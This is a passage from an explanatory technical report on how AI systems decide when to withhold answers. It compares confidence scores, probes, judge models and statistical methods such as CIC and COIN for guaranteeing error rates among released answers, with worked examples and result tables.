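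Grading errors also change the shape of the curve. If a grader rejects 2% of right answers at every level of confidence, the measured risk cannot fall below about 2%, however high the threshold is set. In a small test, one grading error near the top of the ranking can outweigh everything else. If the grader in the first example had wrongly rejected the answer at rank 1, the area would have risen from 0.164 to 0.456, which is worse than the expected area of 0.40 for a random ranking of the actual answers.

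Using several graders helps, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Do Rosario and colleagues used three models from different families and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. Usage limits left 815 gradings short of a vote, and when the researchers restored the missing votes the next day, 12 verdicts changed, 10 of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai's product. Those 12 were only 1.5% of the affected gradings, but the products' selective risks lay within one percentage point of each other.

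A grader must also recognise abstentions, which is harder when an output includes both "I'm not sure" and a likely answer. Before their main test, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their program for detecting abstentions was failing without any warning. If they had not fixed it, their fallback rule would have scored every "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

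## Which signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

Selective answering works only as well as the confidence score it uses. The main kinds of score differ in how much access the operator needs to the model's inner workings and in how many extra model runs they require.

| Score | What it measures | What the operator needs | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model's wording was | Token probabilities | None |
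| P(True) | How probable "True" is when the model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Stated confidence | A percentage or phrase that the model writes | Text | None or one |
| Agreement | How often repeated samples give the same answer | Text | One per sample |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated samples spread over different meanings | Text, and a small model that compares meanings | One per sample |
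| Probe | What a trained classifier finds in the model's internal activity | Activations and graded answers | None |
| Second model as judge | Another model's verdict on the answer | Text | One call to the other model |

### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities the model already calculated for each token. Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead, which ranks answers in the same order.

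The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8, while an answer of five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.59. Averaging the log probabilities and converting the result back to a probability removes this penalty, so the longer answer scores 0.9 and the shorter one 0.8, but neither method is always better.

The probability a model assigns to an answer measures the exact wording, not the underlying claim. Suppose 90% of the model's probability falls on answers that mean Vienna. The model may divide that 90% between "Vienna", "It was Vienna" and "the Austrian capital", so each wording scores much lower than the claim they share. A popular falsehood, meanwhile, can score well because it is common in the training text.

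The scale also changes from task to task. Subramani and colleagues found that the product was too high for multiple-choice exam questions, but too low for summaries and for tool calls (commands a model writes for other software). A threshold set on one of these tasks would be badly wrong on another. Yang and colleagues add that the training that turns a base model into an assistant can make its uncertainty signals worse.

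### The model's verdict on its own answer

P(True) takes one more step. After the model answers, the system shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability that the next token is "True". If *a* and *b* are the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", then

P(True) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the model's logit for "True" is 2 higher than its logit for "False", P(True) is 0.88. The method comes from 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, and it is appealing because checking an answer may be easier than finding one.

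*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether this self-verification is worth the extra model call. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which requires reasoning and knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The next table gives the results for Qwen-7B.

| | Average token likelihood | Self-verification | Summed token likelihood |
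|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, error at 80% coverage | 36.9% | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, error at 50% coverage | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, coverage at 10% error | 0.9% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA, error at 80% coverage | 44.4% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| TruthfulQA, error at 50% coverage | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |
| TruthfulQA, coverage at 10% error | 0.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification did much better than average likelihood, but summed likelihood had an even lower error rate at 80% coverage and needs no extra model call. The comparison is not quite fair, because the summed score was also used to choose its answers, which may have been right more often. Self-verification ranked its answers better (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.75) and released more of them at a strict error limit. An operator with a 10% error limit would therefore choose self-verification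 for ARC-Challenge and summed likelihood for TruthfulQA, even with the same model.

The other models varied even more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about the same size as Qwen-7B, but for it self-verification did worse than average likelihood on both sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, switching from average likelihood to self-verification lowered its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.49, about the same as random scores. The same switch lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.36, which means that its self-verification scores tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the verification prompt raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

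Phalod suggests that a model may detect a mistake in its reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. The models were small and didn't write their own answers, so the exact figures won't apply to a current assistant. But it probably remains true that a score that works for one model and task can be useless or harmful for another, so an operator has to test it on the model and the kind of questions the product will handle.

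### Confidence stated in words

An operator can also tell the model to write something like "Confidence: 78%" beside its answer. This adds a few tokens and works through any interface. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several refinements. In one, the model lists several candidate answers with a percentage for each, which helps reduce overconfidence. Another adds "none of the above" to the list and requires the percentages to total 100. A third lets the model write naturally and converts its hedges into numbers, so "I am not very sure" might become 0.3.

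The weakness of a stated percentage is that the model generates it as text, just as it generates the answer. The percentage may reflect a style of speaking learned in training, and a model trained to sound confident will give high percentages even for wrong answers. Older models also tended to repeat a few round numbers. If a model marks nearly everything 90% or 95%, the operator has few useful thresholds to choose from. Yang and colleagues see good evidence that any link between stated confidence and accuracy comes from accidental features of the training data.

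Results from newer models are more encouraging, but not uniformly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on tasks that require a model to find items on a computer screen. The average AUROC was 0.54 for specialised open models, 0.60 for general open models, and 0.68 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even at 0.68, a wrong answer receives higher confidence than a right one almost a third of the time.

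*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) put forecasting questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and three other models. Probabilities that the models stated gave more accurate forecasts than agreement between samples, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. However, *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found that stated confidence added information to two other signals in only 6 of 18 combinations of models and tests.

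Even if Yang and colleagues are right about the cause, an operator can use the correlation as long as it holds for the questions the product receives. But an accidental correlation may disappear without warning when those questions change.

### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

Because the system picks tokens at random, it can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Drawing *k* samples takes *k* model calls, compared with one call for stated confidence (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues showed that even two samples can help.

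Counting votes is easy if the answers are single words or letters. Free text needs a way to tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and Farquhar and colleagues introduced one, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. The version that Phillips and colleagues use draws ten samples at a setting that allows plenty of variation. A small language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Helsinki" and "It was held in Helsinki" go in the same group, but "Finland" goes in a different one because it does not imply Helsinki.

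Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics. Seven samples mean Helsinki, two mean Stockholm and one means Oslo, so the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is a group's share and ln is the natural logarithm:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten samples had meant Helsinki, there would be one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be zero, because ln 1 is zero. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The selector releases answers with low entropy, so it releases the unanimous answer first.

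Entropy and vote share can disagree because entropy measures uncertainty about the question, while vote share measures support for one particular answer. If the samples split evenly between Helsinki and Stockholm, the leading answer has only half the votes, but the entropy is 0.69 nats, lower than the 0.80 for a seven, two and one split among three answers. A selector using entropy would therefore release the even split first, while a selector using vote share would release it second.

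Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four small models. Its average AUROC was 0.83 on trivia, 0.76 on biomedical questions and 0.70 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.65, 0.66 and 0.62 for average token probability. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them. It can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers. For example, if ten samples each named a different moon of Jupiter, all could be correct, but they would get the worst possible score.

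### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier trained on graded answers to recognize which patterns of activations go with right answers. The answering model doesn't have to run again, so the probe adds almost no computing time. In a test by Subramani and colleagues, the model took almost 16 seconds to generate a response and the probe took less than a ten-thousandth of a second to score it. Phillips and colleagues' probe reads the activations just before the model writes its first token, so a system can abstain without generating an answer.

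Subramani and colleagues compared probes with token probabilities on their scale of usefulness, where a perfect selector scores 1. Averaged over six open models, raw token probabilities scored 0.72 on exam questions and 0.53 on tool calls. Recalibrating them against graded examples raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.78, and the best probes reached 0.83 and 0.88. For one model's tool calls, most of the probes trained on 25 graded examples beat probabilities recalibrated with 1,000.

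On summaries, the best probes scored 0.78, barely better than the 0.77 for recalibrated probabilities. The small gain may be due more to the test than to the method, because a summary counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, which is a weak check on whether it is true.

#### Combining a probe with semantic entropy

Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with the probe to separate Qwen3 4B's trivia answers that had tied scores. The tied answers had near-zero entropy because the samples agreed, and the researchers call the false ones "confidently wrong". The probe gave the tied answers a range of scores, often rating the false ones as riskier. Across the four models, the two signals were only moderately correlated, so each provided some information the other didn't.

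A simple statistical model combines the signals by learning a weight for each. On trivia questions, the gain in AUROC from combining them depends on which model is answering.

| | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Combining entropy with the probe helped Qwen and Gemma, but entropy alone was slightly better for Llama and Ministral. On biomedical questions, the combination lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79 but improved its risk-coverage curve, because it caught more errors among the most confident answers. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe improved most measures on the three question sets.

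Medical exam questions were the main exception. The models got fewer than a quarter of them right, and the probe for Ministral was so weak that adding it cut the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63. Each test used about 150 questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* gives good reason not to rely on entropy alone for models like Qwen3 4B, but its results don't show that every system needs a probe.

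#### Probes and changes of model

A probe also transfers poorly to models it wasn't trained on. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on five open models and tested them on a sixth. The task was to detect hallucinated words in text that the model had written from supplied documents. An ordinary probe scored 51.4 on a scale where 50 is chance, while simple token probabilities scored 59.8.

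This was a hard test for the probe, because two models store similar information in different places and may not use lists of the same length. An operator who upgrades a model but keeps the old probe faces much the same problem. The researchers' own monitor uses attention, a measure of how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and is designed to ignore where a model stores a pattern. It scored 69.4 on unseen models and added 6% to 8% to the running time. It can also score an answer as the model writes it, so a system could stop partway through.

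### A second model as judge

The operator can instead send the question and answer to another model and ask whether the answer is correct. This judge may be larger than the answering model, come from a different developer, or have documents that the answering model was not given.

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten leading models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The study scored the models on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful texts a model accepts and the share of unfaithful texts it rejects. With a standard prompt, all ten scored between 80% and 84%. GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, both scored 81.3%. Better models were therefore not much better judges on this test, though some of the remaining errors may be cases where the human labels are uncertain.

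The judges' stated confidence was easier to improve. Hsiao added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten models, including a drop from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the reduction came from the warning. With the longer prompt, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the five older models and rose by an average of 0.7 for the five newer ones. A prompt tuned on one generation of models may therefore reduce accuracy on another.

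A judge with 82% accuracy can substantially reduce selective risk. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge accepts 82% of the right answers and rejects 82% of the wrong ones. The system releases 738 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so selective risk falls from 10% to 2.4%, but it also withholds 162 right answers. This assumes that the judge doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model. If it does, and accepts half of the wrong answers, selective risk is 6.3%.

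Shared errors happen, as with the outdated asylum payment in Full Fact's test. A judge with access to the current official page would be much more likely to catch such a mistake.

### Errors that repeat every time

Agreement and semantic entropy rely on wrong answers changing from one sample to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stay the same. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more samples. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent.

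Across Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a more capable model's mistakes.

Errors that a model repeats in every sample limit how low selective risk can go. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its samples are unanimous on 760, 700 right and 60 wrong. Releasing only the unanimous answers still gives a selective risk of 7.9%. The threshold can't go any higher than unanimity, and drawing 100 samples instead of ten won't help if the model gives the same answer every time.

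Tan and colleagues measured how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets. The researchers trained the probes on one set and tested them on the other.

| | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
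| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.88 |

Semantic entropy performs much worse on consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have no variation to measure, while some right answers do vary, so the errors can score as more reliable. The other scores all got worse too, which is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it. This suggests that consistent errors look much like correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

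Adding a second model helped the most. The researchers gave the first model's answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined it with the first model's own probe. This works because models tend to make different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and using the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879.

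The low overlap suggests that operators who cannot train probes could use the simpler check of putting the question to another developer's model and withholding the answer if the two answers differ. Tan and colleagues did not test this, and all the models they studied are much weaker than today's leading ones. Models trained on more of the same web pages may share more errors, so an operator should measure the overlap before relying on this check. Where a trusted document exists, checking the answer against it is better still, because the document's errors are unrelated to the model's.

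### When the interface returns only text

Many companies reach a model through its developer's interface, which decides what they can see. Hsiao lists what the main interfaces returned up to March 2026:

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step |
| GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, for the 5 likeliest tokens |
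| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, for the 20 likeliest tokens |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| All Claude models | No |

Operators are getting less access to token probabilities, so a model upgrade can disable a selector that depends on them. Probabilities for only the five most likely tokens should still be enough for P(True), since "True" and "False" will normally be among them. Without any probabilities, an operator can't use token likelihood or the original form of P(True). Probes need the model's activations, which outsiders never had. The operator can still use stated confidence, agreement between answers, semantic entropy counted from samples, and a second model as judge.

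Operators of closed models can replace some of the missing signals. They can ask for the true-or-false verdict several times and use the share of "True" replies as a rough P(True). They can also run a probe on an open model that reads the closed model's answers. When Tan and colleagues gave the text of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Llama3.1-70B and probed only Llama's activations, the AUROC on consistent errors was 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own activations.

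Losing token probabilities may also matter less than it once did. Hsiao compared them with stated confidence in four GPT models that rated the quality of summaries. On qualities that human raters disagreed about, token probabilities held up better for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence about factual answers because it covers only one developer's models and one kind of judgement.

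Wang and Zhang made the broadest comparison of methods that need only text, covering 24 methods, four models and four sets of test conditions. No method was best in every case, but hybrids that combined several signals did well under most conditions. For open questions, it also helped to collect stated confidence over several samples instead of relying on one number. For multiple-choice questions, methods that used the known options had a clear advantage.

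A newer signal comes from the model's written reasoning. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* splits this reasoning into overlapping passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how steadily the passages move towards one of the candidate answers. This measure added information in 16 of the 18 combinations tested and needed fewer samples than a vote. The method works only where the interface shows the reasoning.

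An operator with access only to a model's text output can start cheaply by asking the model how confident it is and repeating the question once. Checking the answer against a model from a different developer is worth the extra cost where a confident, repeated error would do serious harm, because the first two signals are the most likely to miss such an error.

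## Can the error rate among released answers be guaranteed in advance?

An operator can guarantee a limit on selective risk before deploying a system, but the guarantee has a stated chance of failing and holds only if future questions resemble the calibration questions. For example, the operator might want to be 95% confident that no more than 10% of released answers will be wrong in the long run. Researchers usually write the target, here 10%, as α and the permitted chance of failure, here 5%, as δ.

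### Why 5% in a test is not 5% in service

A test covers a finite sample of questions, so its result depends partly on luck. Suppose a threshold's true selective risk is 10%. If a test releases 100 answers, the chance that they contain five errors or fewer is about 6%, and an operator who got that result would estimate the risk at 5% or less.

Luck matters more when the operator uses the test to choose the threshold, because the best result is often a lucky one. If an operator tried 20 thresholds, all with a true selective risk of 10%, and tested each on its own set of 100 released answers, there would be a 69% chance that at least one showed an error rate of 5% or less. In practice the thresholds share one calibration set, so their results tend to rise and fall together. This makes the chance lower than 69%, but still higher than the 6% for a single threshold.

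In their MedQA experiment, Luo and colleagues aimed for 75% accuracy and chose the lowest threshold that reached it on the calibration questions, with no allowance for chance. One version of the model then missed the target on new questions. The rule leaves almost no margin, so slightly worse luck on new questions is enough to cause a miss.

### The CIC procedure

In July 2026 Sijin Dong and Hiroyuki Shinnou described a procedure that does allow for chance, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They call it CIC, and it calibrates the threshold with confidence intervals. It works with any confidence score, though a score that ranks answers badly will leave little to release. In the form that their theorem covers, it has five steps:

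1. Grade a calibration set. The operator runs the finished system on questions like those it will meet in service, and records each answer's confidence score and whether the answer is right.
2. List *K* candidate thresholds before looking at the grades. The list can be an even grid, or percentiles of the scores in a separate pilot set.
3. Divide δ equally among the candidates, so that each has a failure probability of γ = δ/*K*.
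4. For each candidate, count the released answers and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk. The bound may have at most a γ chance of being too low.
5. Keep the most permissive candidate whose bound is no higher than α. If no candidate passes, release nothing and report that the target is out of reach.

Dividing δ by *K* in step 3 lets the operator choose freely in step 5. Each of the *K* bounds has at most a δ/*K* chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most *K* × δ/*K*, or δ. If all the bounds hold, every candidate that passes is safe, and the operator can pick the one that releases the most answers.

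The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration questions together with the future questions would not change their statistics. Exam questions would be a poor calibration set for a benefits helpline, and last year's helpline questions may no longer match this year's. Dong and Shinnou name exchangeability as their assumption, but their proof also assumes that the questions are independent, which is stricter. If 200 calibration questions are 20 questions worded ten ways each, they provide much less evidence than the bounds assume.

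### A worked example

Suppose the target is 10%, δ is 5%, and one threshold releases 200 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed selective risk is 5%. CIC can use either of two upper bounds.

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of released answers and the permitted chance of failure. With *k* errors among *n* released answers, it is

*k*/*n* + √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*)

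For a single threshold, γ is 0.05. The margin is √(2.996/400), or 8.65 percentage points, so the bound is 13.65% and the threshold fails.

The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact probabilities of different numbers of errors. It is the highest error rate at which the probability of *k* errors or fewer is at least γ. In the example the bound is 8.33%, so the threshold passes. A system with that error rate would have a 5% chance of making 10 errors or fewer in 200 answers. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it uses the same margin for every error rate, even though the number of errors varies less when errors are rare.

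If the threshold was one of 20 candidates, γ falls to 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and both bounds rise.

| | One threshold | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 13.65% | 17.24% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 8.33% | 10.95% |

The threshold now fails under both bounds, although it still made 10 errors in 200 answers. A system with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 0.8% chance of making 10 or fewer errors. That is low enough to rule out such a system when the permitted chance is 5%, but not when it is 0.25%. The threshold would pass as one of six candidates but fail as one of seven. A threshold therefore needs less evidence to pass when the list of candidates is shorter, although a shorter list gives the operator less choice.

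More calibration data also helps. With 20 errors in 400 released answers, the observed error rate is still 5%, but the Clopper-Pearson bound for 20 candidate thresholds falls to about 8.9%, and the threshold passes. So when a target is out of reach under CIC, the cause may be a small calibration set rather than a poor model.

Certifying a strict target takes many graded answers, even if the system makes no mistakes. The next table gives the smallest number of released calibration answers that would certify each target with 95% assurance if all of them were correct.

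| Target | Clopper-Pearson, one threshold | Clopper-Pearson, 20 candidates | Hoeffding, one threshold | Hoeffding, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 | 150 | 300 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 | 600 | 1,199 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 14,979 | 29,958 |

These counts include only released answers. If a threshold releases one answer in five, certifying a 1% target error rate with the Clopper-Pearson bound takes about 1,500 graded questions, and more if any released answer is wrong.

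### Choosing a threshold without dividing δ

Dividing δ is the simplest correction for having several candidates, but an operator can avoid it by grading a second set of questions. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sets out both methods for a system that answers mathematical questions. In the second method, the operator chooses a threshold on one set and then calculates a single bound on the other. Since the other set played no part in the choice, the bound can use the whole δ of 5%. If the 200 answers in the worked example came from such a set, the threshold would pass with a bound of 8.33%. The operator can test only one threshold this way, because choosing another after a failure and testing it on the same set would again give thresholds extra chances to pass by luck.

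Another option is fixed-sequence testing. The operator fixes the order of the candidate thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The operator can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Dong and Shinnou write that they use fixed-sequence testing in practice, but their printed algorithm does not stop at the first failure. It tests every confidence score in the calibration set as a threshold, using the full δ each time, and keeps the most permissive one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Their theorem requires a list fixed beforehand and a bound calculated with δ/*K*, so it does not cover this algorithm. They acknowledge that the exact guarantee requires an extra split or correction when scanning the observed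 scores. They justify not dividing δ by saying that selective risk changes almost steadily with the threshold, but that is not enough to prove the guarantee. An operator who wants the guarantee would need to follow the theorem instead of the printed algorithm.

An earlier method, *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. It also calculates a Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson bound at each threshold, and it accepts a threshold only if the bound meets the target there and at every stricter threshold. Wang, Duan and colleagues argue that this makes a correction unnecessary. Nobody could apply the rule literally, because a threshold strict enough to release only one answer has a Clopper-Pearson bound of at least 95%, even if that answer is right. The scan has to start at a threshold that releases enough answers to pass, which means at least 29 for a 10% target. If the operator fixes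 that starting point and the other thresholds in advance, the rule becomes fixed-sequence testing and is sound.

### Three promises that sound alike

CIC limits the share of released answers that are wrong. Other methods come with guarantees that sound much the same but limit something else. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and releases 200 answers, 50 of them wrong. Its coverage is 20% and its selective risk is 25%. An operator could make any of three promises about such a system:

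- Few of the released answers are wrong. The relevant figure is 50/200, or 25%.
- Few questions end in a wrong released answer. The relevant figure is 50/1,000, or 5%.
- For most questions, a set of candidate answers contains at least one right answer. The figures above give no information about this, because it depends on answers the system did not release.

A promise that at most 5% of released answers will be wrong is stronger than a promise that at most 5% of all questions will get a wrong answer, because the released answers can never outnumber the questions. A buyer can convert the second limit into the first by dividing it by coverage, the share of questions the system answers. At 20% coverage, the second promise allows up to 25% of released answers to be wrong.

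### Few wrong answers among those released

Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the first such guarantee for image classifiers in 2017. Lee, Kim and colleagues extended it to free text in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023), where the main obstacle was grading. Exact matching overstates the error rate, so the selector withholds too many answers. They instead count an answer as correct if it implies the reference answer, even if the reference answer does not imply it.

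To reduce human grading, Lee and colleagues also developed a version in which people label only some of the answers. For the rest, they use a model trained to recognise implication, and a separate statistical step limits how often its labels are wrong. In their tests on open and closed models, this version met the desired error levels and released more answers than the methods they compared it with.

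#### What COIN achieved

COIN provides the same kind of guarantee, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published its final version in March 2026. In the 2025 preprint, Wang, Duan and colleagues compared it with conformal alignment, an older method that trains an extra model to predict which answers are right. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, COIN released 85% of the model's right answers at a target error rate of 15%, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. It released all of them at a 19% target, but in Dong and Shinnou's tests the same model was already below that target without a selector, with wrong answers on only 16.8% of these questions.

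Another of COIN's results is a reason for caution. For Vicuna-13B at a 25% target, COIN scored 0.92 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.79 with the Clopper-Pearson bound. The score is the average share of right answers released, counting any trial whose error rate on the test questions exceeds the target as zero. Hoeffding's bound is never the lower of the two, so the version that uses it can't release more answers from the same calibration data. The gap of 0.13 must therefore come from trials scored as zero, which means the Clopper-Pearson version exceeded the target in at least 13% of trials, although δ was 5%. This doesn't disprove the guarantee, because the error rate at a safe threshold can exceed the target by chance on a finite test set. The missing correction may also have contributed.

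#### How much CIC releases

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models, with semantic entropy as the score. They split each set of questions in half 100 times, choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table shows the results for five of the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| | Error rate with no selector | Splits with no threshold, 5% target, Hoeffding | Splits with no threshold, 5% target, Clopper-Pearson | Coverage, 5% target, Clopper-Pearson | Coverage, 10% target, Clopper-Pearson |
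|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 100 | 99 | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 100 | 34 | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 100 | 4 | 39% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 52 | 0 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 | 0 | 62% | almost 100% |

At the 5% target, Hoeffding's bound was nearly useless, while the Clopper-Pearson bound found a threshold in every split for two of these models. The coverage figures are averages over only the splits where a threshold was found. Without a selector, Llama-3.1-8B made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B, but it kept more of its answers at the 5% target, so its confidence score probably ranked answers better.

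Average error rates on the test halves were mostly below the targets. The exceptions were cases where a threshold was hard to find. Vicuna-13B gets 35% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, and with the Clopper-Pearson bound, only 14 of its 100 splits produced a threshold for the 5% target. In those 14 splits, the error rate among released answers on the test half averaged 5.5%.

This can happen even when the guarantee holds. CIC's theorem counts a calibration that finds no threshold as a success, so it limits unsafe thresholds to 5% of all calibrations, not 5% of those that find one. When a target is almost out of reach, the few calibration sets that meet it tend to have unusually few errors by chance. The experiment exaggerates the problem because a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves unusually many in the test half. The correction missing from the printed algorithm also makes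 lucky passes more likely. Even so, an operator who gets a pass after several failed calibrations should not assume 95% assurance that the threshold is safe.

#### Guarantees that hold only on average

CIC and COIN are designed to give high assurance that the particular threshold an operator chooses will meet the target error rate. Some other methods guarantee only that the error rate will meet the target on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. If half of those sets led to a selective risk of 2% and half to 18%, with equal coverage, the average would be 10%, but an operator has only one set, and it could be one that leads to 18%.

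Even an average guarantee is hard to prove for selective risk. Conformal risk control, the standard method, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold tightens, but selective risk can rise or fall, as the steps in a risk-coverage curve show. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly with such losses. He proves guarantees that depend on the procedure's stability, meaning how little its result changes when the data changes slightly.

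A recent method called LEC, for linear expectation constraints, uses a running total to set its threshold for releasing answers. Each released wrong answer adds 1 − α and each released right answer subtracts α, where α is the target error rate. With a 20% target, a wrong answer adds 0.8 and a right one subtracts 0.2, so the total is negative when fewer than 20% of the released answers are wrong. LEC then picks the most permissive threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a constructed case with 25 calibration questions in which LEC's exact average error rate is 20.8%, against a target of 20%. The excess is small, but it shows that LEC does not guarantee its target. Several of these researchers had helped develop LEC.

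Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a threshold only if the data also meets the constraint at every stricter threshold. They claim to control the error rate only as the calibration set grows without limit, so they offer no guarantee for a set of any particular size. At a 15% target, their method had an average error rate of 14.3% with 46% coverage on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% with 59% coverage on medical questions. Its coverage was six to seven percentage points higher than that of a method based on Hoeffding's bound, which does have a guarantee for finite sets.

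Wang, Ye and colleagues propose a replacement for LEC. It starts with a threshold certified as safe on a separate set of questions, then loosens it only as far as a proven margin allows. The table gives two of their results at a 20% target.

| | LEC | Starting threshold | After loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B: coverage | 99.96% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B: selective risk | 16.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
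| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B: coverage | 34.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B: selective risk | 19.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, the system could have released nearly every answer and still met the target, so requiring the proof reduced its coverage by more than a fifth for no practical benefit. On TriviaQA, requiring the proof left almost no coverage. The safety margin at the starting threshold is coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and the selective risk, so a threshold that releases very few answers has a small margin even if those answers are accurate.

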